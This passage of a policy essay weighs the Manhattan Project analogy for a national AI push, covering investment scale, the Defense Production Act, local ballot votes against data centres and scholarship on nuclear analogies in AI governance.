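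In the newsletter, Tooze also passes on a colleague's remark. Esteban Actis argues that stopping the Manhattan Project in 1942 would not have disturbed the American economy, but stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring it down. Another issue, *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026), quotes the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6% of GDP a year, nine times the bomb project's share in its most expensive year. Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) puts the amount already invested in American AI at more than $3.1 trillion, much of it borrowed against unproven revenues.

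Still, the United States has stopped a far bigger mobilization. Military spending fell from well over a third of GDP in 1945 to about 5% in 1947, and unemployment stayed around 4% because households had savings and wanted cars and houses. People who had lent money for the war were also safe, because the Treasury owed interest on war bonds regardless of military spending. Many of AI's lenders, by contrast, get paid only if AI companies earn enough. A sudden halt to the AI buildout could therefore do more damage in financial markets than the end of the war did, even though AI is a much smaller part of the economy. The damage would also depend on what was halted. A ban on training larger models would leave existing data centres with paying customers, but it would eliminate much of the growth that investors have paid for.

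Actis is probably wrong that the whole economy would collapse, but he and Tooze are right about the incentives. Roosevelt could have cancelled the atomic bomb project in 1943 without ruining any shareholders. A president who wanted to pause AI would face millions of shareholders, many with retirement savings in technology shares.

### A weapon with an end date

The Army wanted a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and it wanted one before the war ended. Aircraft and tank production also had an end date, though nobody knew it in advance, and officials cancelled many contracts in August 1945. AI developers have no final product to work toward. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes AI's strategic value as continuous, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

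An AI mobilization would be hard to end because officials would always have a better model to aim for. Workers and companies put up with rationing and long hours during the war partly because they expected them to end. Officials running an AI project would find it hard to say when people could return to their own priorities and when the project would stop taking their electricity.

However, the bomb was a finished product for only a few years. Wellerstein notes that the American nuclear programme languished after the war, but it revived in the late 1940s, and hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles followed. The Manhattan Project accounts for less than half of one percent of the $5.5 trillion that Tooze cites. Officials who thought in 1942 that they were buying one weapon had started a programme with no obvious end, which is perhaps the more useful precedent for AI.

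### One customer or a billion

The government was the atomic bomb's only customer, so it could set the specification and the deadline. AI companies build largely what businesses and perhaps a billion ordinary users want. A defence department that wants something different is one buyer among many, and has to pay enough to change the companies' plans.

*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the Army with building the secret towns, guarding the facilities and creating the conditions in which scientists could work. This suggests a part of the wartime model that could survive this difference, since a government can provide land, guards and counterintelligence to companies that sell most of their product to other customers. The government would have less authority over them than Groves had. He could remove anyone he considered a security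 risk from government-owned plants, whereas a company can turn down help that comes with too many conditions.

### Secrecy and the decision to release

The Manhattan Project lost no revenue by keeping the bomb secret, because the bomb was never going to earn any money. AI Frontiers points out that trained models are software, and that companies must make them widely available to profit from them. A government that kept the best models secret would have to use public money to replace the revenue that is supposed to pay for the data centres. The Modern War Institute adds that much recent progress came from models that developers published for anyone to use, while the bomb's scientists worked in "monastic, state-imposed isolation".

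*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) discusses three parts of the nuclear comparison that Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected, which are command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She finds the comparison useful for command because the US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model. The harm from a release would come later and less directly, for example when people used the model to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. She thinks both arrangements give one person too much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power.

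Situational Awareness objects, in *IV. The Project*, to leaving "random CEOs" in command. Copying nuclear command would only partly address this concern. Launching nuclear weapons is one of the decisions on which American presidents face the fewest checks, so the change would transfer power from several executives to one politician. Voters can remove a president, which is an advantage, but only every four years.

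Gibbons' picture of executives deciding alone also needs some qualification. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that government action took two of the most capable American models offline for 18 days in June.

### Forty-one local votes

In late 1942 and 1943 the Army told about 3,000 people near Oak Ridge and 1,500 at Hanford to leave their homes, some with a few weeks' notice, and did not tell them why. They could contest the price of their land in court but had no vote on the project.

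On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that data centres lost in all but one.

| Place | What voters did |
|---|---|
| Ohio (21 measures) | Five towns banned data centres outright, and four banned those using more than 25 MW |
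| Illinois (7 measures) | Backed moratoriums or restrictions, or rejected proposals to allow data centres |
| One community in Wisconsin | Required voter approval for any development costing over $450 million |
| One community each in California and Florida | Banned new data centres |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected extra reviews of industrial projects, the industry's only win |

These limits would exclude any large AI data centre. Colossus 2 draws nearly forty times the 25 MW limit, and at Epoch AI's estimate of $29 billion per gigawatt, the $450 million limit would buy about 16 MW.

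Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters opposed data centres. Citizens' campaigns put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so the votes took place mostly where opponents were already organized, and the figure doesn't represent the whole country. Some votes were only advisory, and a company that loses in one town can try the next. Opposition also extends beyond those towns. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio in November, had called his opponent "the face of data centers".

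The voters' complaints were mostly local: electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and pressure on the grid. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time" he knocked on doors. Nobody asked these voters whether the United States should beat China to AGI, so they may support that goal. But the results show that, if they believe there is a national emergency, most of them do not think it obliges their town to host a data centre.

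### Powers available without a war

The government can use the Defense Production Act without a declared war. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, which was undeclared. But Congress let the Act's strongest powers lapse in 1953. These were the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

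Presidents have used the surviving powers for many purposes. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act in June 2026 to replace weapons after the conflict with Iran. In October the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the Act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Boudreau's *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026) describes a similar use to get more capacity from power lines, which could directly help data centres. Farber's *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) shows how broad the term "national defense" has become.

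In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a war measure into a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. With the Act used this broadly, AI would easily qualify for such subsidies. Congress seems content with the law. It let the Act lapse briefly in late 2025, then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill to modernize it (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

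The Act is much less useful for overcoming local opposition or a lack of funding. None of its surviving parts lets the president override local zoning. Federal land is largely exempt from zoning, which makes the old nuclear sites attractive. Congress could also let data-centre companies compel landowners to sell, as it did for builders of interstate gas pipelines, but this year's results will not encourage many members to vote for it.

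The Act also doesn't supply money on a wartime scale, since the $150 million for refineries would buy only about 5 MW of data centre capacity. The legal commentary site CAFE asks whether a president can create a programme comparable to the Manhattan Project by executive order, as Trump tried to do with Genesis. It notes that big science programmes generally need Congress to authorize and fund them, as it did for Apollo.

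Peacetime law therefore makes it easier for officials to restrict AI than to build the infrastructure for it. They could use export controls to stop two AI models within days, but they could not build one large data centre without an appropriation.

### What a partial match can teach

Defenders of historical comparison reply that the two cases don't have to match. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She acknowledges the usual objections, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies, and is hard to detect. But she found that many researchers use nuclear history in ways that don't require close similarity. They use it to describe rivalry between states, to warn about policies that failed, and to justify discussing ambitious proposals.

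The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind. He therefore rejected plans to leave safety work until just before a powerful AI is ready. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in the review, studied the period from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving control of atomic energy to an international body. The proposals failed, but they show that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical ideas respectable.

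A comparison of motives can also hold when ownership differs. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons scientists gave for building something they feared. He found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. Profit, which Tooze would presumably call a new reason, can add to these reasons without replacing them.

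Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but she included only works that use it to derive insights for AI, so her sample was likely to favour the view that it is useful. Most wartime analogies in the AI debate also have a different purpose from the research she defends. A researcher can learn from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, but someone who cites the Manhattan Project to justify a budget cannot benefit from such a mismatch in the same way, because their argument depends on the project's approach working again.

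### An emergency that people may yet recognize

The other reply is that public opinion can change, since the wartime emergency was also contested at first. Roosevelt proclaimed a limited national emergency in September 1939 and an unlimited one in May 1941, while Americans were still arguing bitterly about whether to stay out of the war. In August 1941 the House of Representatives voted to keep drafted soldiers in the Army by just one vote. Aircraft production still tripled that year. A government can evidently begin to mobilize before most people accept the need, as long as Congress funds it.

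An attack using AI on the power grid or a hospital system might rally public support for an AI buildout, as Pearl Harbor did for the war. But the Modern War Institute expects people to recognize superintelligence slowly, through a series of disputed steps, which would leave a president with no obvious moment to ask for emergency powers.

Even people who recognize an emergency might want the opposite of a buildout. After Pearl Harbor, nobody thought fewer bombers would make the country safer. If an AI system caused a disaster, many Americans would conclude that companies should stop building more powerful ones, and in Ohio a large majority already wants to pause the data centres. Gibbons similarly argues that the government needs time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) also puts domestic controls ahead of international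 agreements. Such an emergency could justify extraordinary powers, which a government might use to ration chips or close a training cluster.
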